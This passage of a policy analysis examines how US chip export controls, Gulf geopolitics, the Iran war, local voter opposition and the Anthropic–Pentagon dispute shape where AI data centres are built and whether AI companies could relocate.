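The November rule narrows that exemption. It requires a licence for chips going to a data centre that will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in a D:5 country or Macau. At 40,000 TPP per chip, the limit is 300 chips, which fill just over four racks and make up less than 1% of the example facility. Splitting a customer's computing across several sites does not necessarily avoid the limit. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says that linked data centres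 count together. The rule also applies if an owner takes on such a customer after the chips have arrived. Data centres that already had such a customer must obtain a licence by mid-February 2027 or risk future restrictions on their chip supply.

The rule could sharply reduce the value of a data centre built in Malaysia for a Chinese tenant such as ByteDance, TikTok's parent. It exempts commercial recommender systems, so ByteDance may still be able to use the chips to choose which videos people see. But its data-centre provider would need to get a licence for ByteDance to train a language model on more than about 300 chips.

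These controls still do not cover renting chips to other customers. An Emirati bank or a French manufacturer can rent American chips in Finland, Texas or Abu Dhabi without an export licence.

### A rule that lasted four months

In January 2025, just before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required a licence to export advanced chips almost anywhere in the world, and would have introduced controls on the weights of the most capable closed AI models. Eighteen allies, including Finland, Canada and Australia, could have imported chips fairly freely. Most other countries, including the UAE, Saudi Arabia, India and Poland, would each have had a national allowance of 790 million TPP (total processing performance, a measure of computing power)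 through 2027.

At 40,000 TPP per chip, that allowance would cover about 19,750 chips. Even if one independent owner in Abu Dhabi had received all of it, the chips would have filled only 52% of the example facility, whereas the same building in Finland could have been full. The empty part of the shell would have cost about $75 million a year in capital charges. An extra $42 million a year would wipe out the UAE's cost advantage, so the chip cap alone would have made the site uncompetitive.

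American hyperscalers could apply for a separate approval that let them exceed national allowances. An Amazon site in Abu Dhabi would therefore have been worth more than an identical one owned by a local landlord. The hyperscalers still had to keep at least half their AI computing in the United States and no more than 7% in any one country outside the favoured group.

On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. On 15 May, the United States and the UAE announced the 5-gigawatt Abu Dhabi campus, fifty times the size of the example facility. The land, the electricity supply and the distance to Iran had not changed that week. BIS did not formally withdraw the rule until November 2026, so for eighteen months companies could not be sure which parts still applied.

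An owner who relies on today's more generous terms takes a similar risk. BIS eased its rules for the UAE in July 2026 without public consultation, effective the day it released them, and could tighten them as quickly. Suppose a site is meant to run for twelve years with new chips every four, and the US government cuts off its chip supply before the first replacement. If each year contributes equally to the site's value, the owner loses about 59% of that value at a 6% discount rate. Even without a war, a 6% chance of such a cut-off would cancel the UAE's 3.5% lead in the Carnegie model.

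### Moving 10,000 accelerators

At the example facility's prices, 10,000 accelerators cost about $474 million with their servers and networking. They fill 139 racks and weigh about 195 tonnes. Moving them from Abu Dhabi to Finland would require 26 MW of power at the new site and about $2 million for air freight.

The operator first has to check how the chips entered the UAE. Since July 2026, approved companies have been able to import them without a licence. Chips imported earlier needed one. Such licences usually name the user and may restrict where the chips can go. The operator would need BIS to approve any move the licence did not allow.

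The US does not require a licence to export chips to Finland, so an operator can usually move chips there from the UAE without one if they entered the UAE without one. The operator must still check the new user's parent company and any large customer headquartered in China. It would probably also need customs clearance in Finland and an Emirati export permit, because the UAE has its own controls on strategic goods.

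The company that sends the chips abroad applies for any American licence. In a colocation building, that would normally be the tenant, who owns the machines. If the company needs no licence, the paperwork might take a few weeks, during which it can drain and pack the racks. If it needs one, a 1995 presidential order gives the agencies 90 days to decide or pass the case to the president, but time spent waiting for information may not count. Large deals in the Gulf have taken longer. G42 waited about six months between the UAE's 2025 agreement and its first large approval.

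The operator can keep the machines running and earning income in Abu Dhabi until the licence arrives, but an attack could come before then. A light strike would cost this operator up to about $350 million. At a 10% yearly chance of attack, waiting six months adds about $17 million to the expected loss.

| New host | American operator | Emirati operator |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No export licence | No export licence |
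| Finland, Canada or India | No licence for the destination | No licence for the destination |
| Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil | No licence, but reports to BIS | Licence |
| Saudi Arabia or Oman | Licence | Licence |

The table assumes that the operator keeps using the chips itself, has no large Chinese customers and is not bound by an earlier licence. The last row presents a problem for operators that want to stay in the region. Salalah, in southern Oman, is much farther from Iran than Abu Dhabi is, but permission to put advanced chips there is harder to get than permission to leave them in Abu Dhabi. If BIS refused permission, the operator could choose another country or sell the machines to an approved user in the UAE.

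Moving only the customers' work avoids nearly all of this. Copying software and data to Finland moves no chips, and BIS has removed the Diffusion Rule's controls on model weights. The government can still restrict a model in other ways, as its June order to Anthropic showed. Customers could be running again within days if someone had 10,000 accelerators to rent. At $10 per chip-hour, those would cost $73 million a month, compared with $4–5 million for space and power for the operator's own machines. An operator with a building and power ready could therefore rent capacity for a month or two while its chips travelled, then switch back to its own machines.

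### What the UAE gave for its chips

The United States has required licences for advanced chips going to the UAE since 2023. Officials feared that China would get access to the chips through G42, which had used Huawei equipment and invested in Chinese companies. G42 began replacing its Chinese hardware and sold its Chinese holdings. In April 2024, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 under a security agreement that the US and UAE governments supported.

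The May 2025 deal offered much more. Reuters reported at the time that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies operating there. Each year's chips would fill about 13 example facilities, so filling the 5-gigawatt campus would take almost four years. In return, the UAE promised to bring its security rules closer to America's, to prevent chips from being diverted, and to build or finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as its own. At the example facility's price, matching the whole campus in the United States would cost $150 billion.

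The licences arrived slowly. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that Washington had approved the first sales under the deal after the UAE made firm plans for matching investment. Microsoft said the next month that it had permission to send chips equivalent to 60,400 of Nvidia's A100s. The A100 dates from 2020, so by TPP that is only about 5,000 to 7,500 of the newest chips at the time. The Commerce Department then approved up to 35,000 of the newest chips for G42, slightly fewer than the example facility holds, subject to security and reporting requirements.

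The UAE got better export terms partly because of the war. In July 2026, BIS moved it into Group A:5, making it the first Arab country in the group, according to Ata's *Major US boost for UAE* (2026). The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) cites the UAE's "key role advancing U.S. interests" in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. It also cites more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States and the presence of an American export control officer in the UAE.

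Chips can now enter the UAE without a licence only if BIS has approved the recipient, so press reports of licence-free entry went too far, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE*. UAE government agencies qualify, but state-owned companies do not automatically. The other approved recipients are G42, its subsidiary Core42 and eight American companies with their subsidiaries, according to Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE*. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) lists Amazon, Apple and xAI among the American companies. Other companies can apply, and BIS has 30 days to decide. BIS has also said it will look favourably on licence applications involving MGX, the Abu Dhabi investment fund. The summary of the November rule mentions no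 change to these terms.

G42 and Core42 lose their approval on 6 April 2027 unless they become American companies or BIS approves them again. (Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) quotes a passage of the rule that gives 10 April.) If G42 moves its headquarters to the United States, the Abu Dhabi campus will have an American owner, although its hardware will stay in place. Washington could then give the owner orders more easily, and Iran would have another reason to treat the site as American.

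Saudi Arabia has a similar but less generous arrangement. In November 2025, its state-backed company Humain received approval for up to 35,000 chips, the same number as G42. Humain has promised not to buy Huawei equipment, and the Saudi company DataVolt said it would invest $20 billion in American data centres and energy. But Saudi Arabia did not join the UAE in Group A:5 in July. Amazon therefore appears to need a licence to send advanced chips to its new Saudi region but not to Abu Dhabi, even though parts of Saudi Arabia are much farther from Iran.

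### Towards home or towards danger?

Export controls give companies a reason to build in the United States, where they need no export licence and don't risk a change in a host country's status under the rules. American companies also have an advantage in countries such as Malaysia, where their local competitors need licences. Most new AI computing goes to the United States, but this is weak evidence that controls keep it there, because the country also has cheap power, plenty of capital and most of the leading AI companies, and Washington had loosened its rules for many countries the year before.

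There is better evidence that export controls affect ownership. G42 has a deadline to become American, Chinese companies have lost easy access to rented chips, and American companies can avoid licences in five countries where other owners need them. Moving a headquarters can be easier than moving a data centre, so an owner may respond to a chip rule by changing its corporate structure rather than relocating the data centre.

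Export controls can also encourage companies to build data centres in dangerous places when Washington uses access to chips to reward an ally. It gave the UAE easier access partly because the country had helped in the war against Iran, but that help was also why the UAE was under attack. Eleven days after the July rule took effect, Iran fired cruise missiles at Amazon's data centres in Bahrain. GovAI found no intrinsic cost advantage in building in the UAE, which makes it more likely that political deals and Gulf money explain much of the planned campus.

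An American company can already buy the same chips for a site in Texas, so access to them in the Gulf only removes an obstacle. Gulf money, electricity and customers have to attract the company, and OpenAI's unsigned lease suggests that they may not be enough. G42, however, cannot build a large campus at home without access to chips. The reward of chip access therefore probably does more to keep Emirati capital in range of Iranian missiles than to bring American capital there. The promise of matching investment partly offsets this, because each gigawatt the UAE builds at home should also lead to one in the United States.

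Washington could reduce the danger by offering allies chips in safer places, perhaps with guaranteed access to sites in Finland or Canada. The UAE would probably accept that only as an addition to its own campus, because it wants the industry, the jobs and control over the machines as well as the computing power.

Chinese chips could eventually weaken American influence over these decisions. A host that could buy enough of them would keep its data-centre industry even if Washington refused a licence, and Iran might have less reason to attack a site with Chinese equipment and owners. China currently makes too few. Bloomberg reported in 2025 that Huawei had offered customers in the Gulf and Southeast Asia only a few thousand older chips. Even with Huawei's newer 910C, an operator would need about three chips to match the TPP of one in the example facility, and would use much more electricity.

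A Gulf state that bought Chinese chips could also lose its supply of American ones. The UAE gained access to American chips partly by removing Chinese technology, and BIS warned companies in May 2025 that using Huawei's advanced AI chips could violate American export controls. A Gulf government can threaten to buy Chinese chips when bargaining with Washington, but carrying out the threat would mean giving up most of its planned computing.

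## Pressure from governments and voters on where firms build

Governments have other ways besides chip licences to influence where a company builds. They can stop buying from it, subsidise a site at home, tax one abroad or refuse a building permit. The table gives a documented case for each of the main methods. Some cases come from other industries, where governments have used the method more openly.

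| Lever | Documented case | Effect on where a company builds |
|---|---|---|
| Public contracts | In March 2026, the Pentagon ordered Anthropic's products out of its systems | Costs the company sales wherever its servers are |
| Subsidies and public land | In July 2025, the US Energy Department chose four of its own sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee, for AI data centres | Makes building at home cheaper or quicker |
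| Tariffs and investment demands | In 2025, Japan promised to invest $550 billion in the United States in return for lower tariffs | Draws foreign money to the country that sets the tariff |
| Emergency production powers | In March 2020, President Trump ordered General Motors to make ventilators | Could put the government first in the queue for computing on its soil |
| Data-localisation law | In July 2021, India barred Mastercard from taking on new customers for about eleven months because it had not kept payment data solely in India | Forces a company to keep servers where its customers are |
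| Permits | In July 2026, New York halted new data centres above 50 MW for up to a year | Delays planned sites or sends them elsewhere |
| Pressure on local staff | In September 2021, Russia threatened to prosecute Google and Apple employees, and both companies removed an opposition voting app | Makes it risky to employ people in a country, even if the servers are abroad |

For an unbuilt site, permits matter more than subsidies. In the Carnegie model, losing state tax incentives costs an American site $338 million, while a year's delay costs $543 million. Governments court investors before construction, but once a site is running, its owner can no longer threaten to build elsewhere and the government can demand more. Economists call this the obsolescing bargain.

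### A tax on building abroad

On 20 November 2026, President Trump said that American companies building AI data centres in other countries would face "a tremendous tax". He did not explain how he would enforce it (Daly and Cooper 2026, *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*). He also said he had not yet told his officials, and named a planned data centre in Finland as one his administration would not allow (Mollman 2026, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*). No draft or order appears to have followed by early December, and Congress would normally have to vote on a new tax.

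President Trump's plan to tax US companies that build data centres abroad could affect large investments. Google has committed €13 billion to computing infrastructure and related assets in Finland, and Amazon plans to invest €18 billion in Germany next year, partly in data centres, according to *Trump announces plan to tax US companies that build data centers abroad* (Deutscher, 2026). It is unclear whether the tax would cover ordinary cloud sites, many of which also contain AI chips.

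Even a moderate tax could change a company's decision. Suppose a company expects a year's delay at home but could build the example facility on time in Finland. The delay would cost $543 million, or 18% of the all-in cost. A one-off tax of 18% on the Finnish site would cancel that advantage, and a lower rate would probably be enough, because the Carnegie model already ranks Finland slightly below the United States. But a company that has to keep European customers' data in Europe would have to pay the tax, rent space from someone else or give up the customers.

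### Was building in the Gulf a loyalty test?

Responsible Statecraft claims that Washington made the placement of Gulf data centres a "loyalty test". The magazine belongs to the Quincy Institute, which favours a less military American foreign policy.

Washington required G42 and Humain to drop Chinese technology in exchange for chips, and it later rewarded the UAE for helping against Iran. During his Gulf tour in May 2025, Trump secured more than $2 trillion in investment pledges, including commitments on AI. Siding with Washington also carried a risk, since G42 became one of only two non-American companies on an Iranian target list.

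But these conditions applied to Gulf governments and their companies. No public evidence shows Washington using orders or threats to make an American company build there, and the companies had commercial reasons to choose the Gulf. Brookings lists cheap energy, permissive siting rules and the region's sovereign wealth, which matters to AI developers that rely on private capital. OpenAI has not signed its Abu Dhabi lease and has faced no visible punishment. Trump's November threat was also pressure against building in the Gulf, because he proposed to penalise American companies for building abroad and mentioned no exception for the region.

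The claim is therefore largely right about the Gulf states, which had to choose a side to get the chips, but it is unsupported for American companies.

### Opposition from American voters

In the United States, the pressure on companies comes increasingly from the public. Gallup found that 70% of Americans oppose building AI data centres in their local area, according to AGSI's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer*. A survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center in June and July found that opposition to local data centres had risen from 49% to 61% in four months. Because the surveys are separate, Gallup's higher figure is not evidence of a further rise.

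Opposition crosses party lines. In the Annenberg survey, nearly 70% of Democrats, 54% of Republicans and 53% of independents opposed a data centre in their community. Among people under 30, 70% did. Voters worry about noise and the electricity, water and land that the sites use, according to Trapnell (2026) in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, stresses utility bills and pollution.

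On 3 November, communities in ten states voted on 41 local ballot measures about data centres, 21 of them in Ohio. Trapnell reports that voters backed restrictions or bans in all but one. Bloomberg also found only one town in favour of data centres, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). *Where Do the Data Centers Go When Every Town Says No?* (Kump, 2026) gives a slightly lower early count from Ballotpedia, in which 38 bans or pauses passed, 28 of them with more than 70% of the vote. Four Ohio communities banned data centres that use more than 25 MW and five others banned all data centres, so the example facility would be illegal in all nine.

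States have moved more slowly. On 14 July, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the first statewide data centre moratorium. It lasts up to a year while officials study how large data centres affect the grid, water and air (Data Center Watch, *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*, 2026). It halted $10 billion of development, according to the headline of Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026). By the time Hochul signed it, legislators in 14 states had introduced bills to restrict new data centres. Maine's legislature had passed a moratorium earlier, but the governor vetoed it.

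More states may follow after the November elections. *建不建数据中心，美国一道难题* (张 and 文, 2026) reports that of the 34 governors whose victories the Associated Press had confirmed by early November, 32 supported tighter rules, including 12 who supported a ban or moratorium. The most important could be Gina Hinojosa in Texas, who promised an immediate pause in approvals. If the pause lasted a year, Finland and Canada would become better choices than Texas, but it is too early to say whether she can deliver it.

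Congress has concentrated on who pays for the power that data centres use. In September, the House voted 417–3 to make AI data centres bear the full cost of the power plants and transmission lines they need. In November, the Senate voted 62–33 for its own energy bill, which would make large data centres pay more of their electricity costs. An owner should prefer these measures to a moratorium, since a year's delay costs more than even a doubled electricity price.

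Given the $543 million cost of a year's delay, an owner could afford to pay a town a great deal for a prompt permit. In a town of 10,000 people, that cost comes to about $54,000 per person. Trump has urged communities to "make them pay you", and companies are already offering more money and asking for fewer tax breaks, according to Daly and Cooper. Payments approaching $54,000 per person might win over voters who worry about their bills, but probably not those who object to the noise or the loss of farmland.

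### Abroad, or to another county?

Some American companies are building abroad. In September, Anthropic leased a campus in Queensland, Australia, with a planned capacity of 2.16 gigawatts, according to the Chinese news site ifeng's *特朗普一句话搅乱硅谷* (2026). The campus is due to open in stages from 2027 and run Claude for local users. OpenAI has signed a letter of intent for a 500-megawatt site in Argentina. Meta plans a 1-gigawatt data centre in Alberta, Canada, its largest outside the United States, according to Huxiu's *AI基建加速外迁* (2026). The article attributes such moves to power shortages and local opposition in the United States.

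The three projects total less than 3.7 gigawatts, while OpenAI's August lease in the United States is for 10. Local opposition stalled $130 billion of American projects in three months, according to Bloomberg figures in Stan (2026), *Big Tech’s charm offensive to get data centres built*. That is about 4.3 gigawatts at the example facility's all-in price, or about 11 if the $130 billion covers only land, power and buildings. Either amount is small compared with the more than 430 gigawatts of disclosed American projects that the consultancy Wood Mackenzie counted in October.

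That total may overstate what will be built. 张 and 文 report that about 59% of the projects are under construction. If the same share applied to capacity, roughly 250 gigawatts would be under construction, seven times what the country had in 2025. The count presumably includes whole campuses where work has begun on only one building, and companies may never finish many of them.

Companies also have mixed reasons for building abroad. Ifeng cites faster service for local users, data-localisation rules and, in some places, cheaper land and electricity. Anthropic would have had some reason to put servers in Australia even without opposition from American towns. There seems to be no public account of a particular project that was rejected by an American town and then moved overseas. In *If America Doesn’t Want Data Centers, Where Will They Go?*, Barnes (2026) forecasts that companies may look to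 Latin America for more accommodating governments.

Most of the displaced capacity has probably stayed in the United States so far. A company that loses a vote in one Ohio town can try the next county or another state, and Trump mentioned West Virginia as a place that wants data centres. The American share of new AI computing was still rising in the first half of 2026, but the new chips went into buildings that companies had mostly planned before opposition grew. This year's votes will not affect these figures until 2027 or later. If several large states adopted moratoriums at once, companies would have fewer domestic sites to choose from, and more would look abroad.

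Some of that capacity could end up in the Gulf. AGSI describes Saudi Arabia and the UAE as competing for it, and 张 and 文 report that Microsoft plans to invest more than $10 billion in cloud and AI infrastructure in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Qatar and the UAE by 2030. Delays at home make the danger there easier to accept. If opposition delays the American site by a year, the UAE's cost advantage grows by $543 million, and the yearly chance of a light strike that would cancel it rises from about 3.4% to about 8.6%:

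($352 million + $543 million) / 8.38 / $1.24 billion = 8.6%

Here $352 million is the UAE's peacetime lead, and 8.38 is the twelve-year discount factor used earlier. Ohio voters who reject a data centre could therefore unintentionally help to push a firm to build one within range of Iranian missiles.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

A company could also try to escape pressure by leaving its home country. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, is the best recent test of how hard a home government can press an AI company.

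The dispute began over contract terms that let the military use Claude but prohibited its use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February, he gave Anthropic three days to accept, and it refused on the 26th. A week later, he formally determined that Claude was a supply-chain risk, and on 6 March the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. These dates come from a court opinion summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026).

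Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had designated it a supply-chain risk under two different laws, and the courts disagreed. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, found that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make Claude unreliable for military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not a supply-chain risk under the law (ABC News, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

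In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Asks Full D.C. Circuit to Rehear Challenge*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably grant the request (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). He cites three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed panel rulings that had favoured the executive. Judge Lin's ruling remains in force.

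The Pentagon has been moving its classified AI work off Anthropic's models while its court case with the company continues. In September, its chief technology officer said it had moved about 90% of that work and expected to move the rest that month, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. A presidential memo in June barred suppliers from disabling or altering, without permission, a model that the armed forces depend on.

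The lost contract was worth at most $200 million, about what the example facility could earn in one month at full capacity. The designation could cost much more if defence contractors stopped using Claude in their other work, although it formally covers only the department's systems.

Australia signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic that, according to Huxiu, removes policy obstacles to data centres there. This is evidence that Australia wants Anthropic's investment, but not that it is offering the company refuge from the US government. Huxiu does not connect the memorandum with the Pentagon dispute, and Anthropic has announced no plan to move its headquarters.

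### Could an AI company leave its home state?

Leaving would work only if the things the company needs could go with it and the new home state pressed it less.

Access to chips would be a problem from the start for an AI company that moved its headquarters out of the United States. Companies like Anthropic rent much of their computing from American cloud companies, so the machines would stay where they are. The company would also lose the licence exemption that American companies have for Malaysia and four other countries, and the US government could later tighten the rules for its new home country.

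An AI company's staff are free to move abroad, but many would not want to. A researcher in San Francisco who declined to relocate could easily find a job with a competitor, and the company would lose some of the people who make it valuable. It could let them stay in an American office, but the US government would still have power over that office.

Capital is the easiest resource for a company to take with it when it relocates. Investors buy shares in companies all over the world, and Gulf funds already own stakes in Anthropic. Selling an American company to a foreign buyer would be harder, because the US government can block such sales on national security grounds.

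Most private customers could keep buying from a foreign supplier, but the US government and its contractors might not be able to. Leaving the US could also make the supply-chain label easier to defend. Judge Henderson relied partly on the history of the law, which she said was concerned with hostile states. A company based in an allied country would still be very different from a hostile state, but it could no longer point out that it was American.

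Legal duties are the hardest for a company to escape by moving. If an American company reincorporates abroad and its old shareholders still own at least 80% of it, US tax law generally continues to treat it as American unless it does substantial business in its new country. Export controls on technology also apply after a move. Manus, an AI company founded in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. When Meta announced that December that it would buy Manus, China still opened a review of whether the deal complied with Chinese export controls.

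Another state would probably not press the company less, either. In 2025, Britain ordered Apple to give it access to encrypted customer data, and Apple withdrew its strongest encryption there. A 2018 Australian law lets the government order technology companies to help its investigators. Constantin notes that the EU's AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes, so a European AI company that refused military work would have to rely on its contract. It could not appeal to a regulator, though it would not face a designation like Anthropic's.

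Leaving entirely therefore looks expensive and would free the company from only part of the pressure. Anthropic instead went to court, where it has so far won one ruling and lost another.

### Moving the headquarters, the servers or both

Partial moves are more realistic. Suppose three American AI companies each plan ten sites like the example facility, all in the United States. The first moves its headquarters to an allied country. The second keeps its headquarters where it is but builds four of its sites abroad, each in a different country. The third moves its headquarters and also builds four sites abroad in the same way.

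| | Headquarters only | Servers only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing on American soil | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| Computing that each foreign host can shut down | None | 10% | 10% |
| Government that can give orders to the parent company | New home state | United States | New home state |
| Dependence on American chips | Full | Full | Full |
| Strongest bargaining position with | The new home state, before the move | Towns, states and hosts that want the next site | The same, plus some protection from American orders |

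A company that moves only its headquarters gains the least. The government of its new home may offer tax breaks or public contracts to attract it, but the US government can still close all its data centres. After the move, the company also has less to offer its new government.

Spreading its servers across several jurisdictions gives a company bargaining power with local and foreign governments. If Ohio or Finland demands too much, the company can build its next site in Alberta. It gains much less bargaining power with its home country's government, which can tax the foreign sites, withhold their replacement chips or give orders to the parent company.

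The company that spreads both is the hardest for any one government to control, but it answers to at least five governments and still has most of its computing in the United States. It would also have to pay for the move before finding out whether its new home state was easier to deal with.

With its Queensland lease, Anthropic is most like the second company. The site could help keep Claude running for Australians if American states stopped approving data centres. It would not have helped against the US government's order in June, which restricted the models wherever the servers were.
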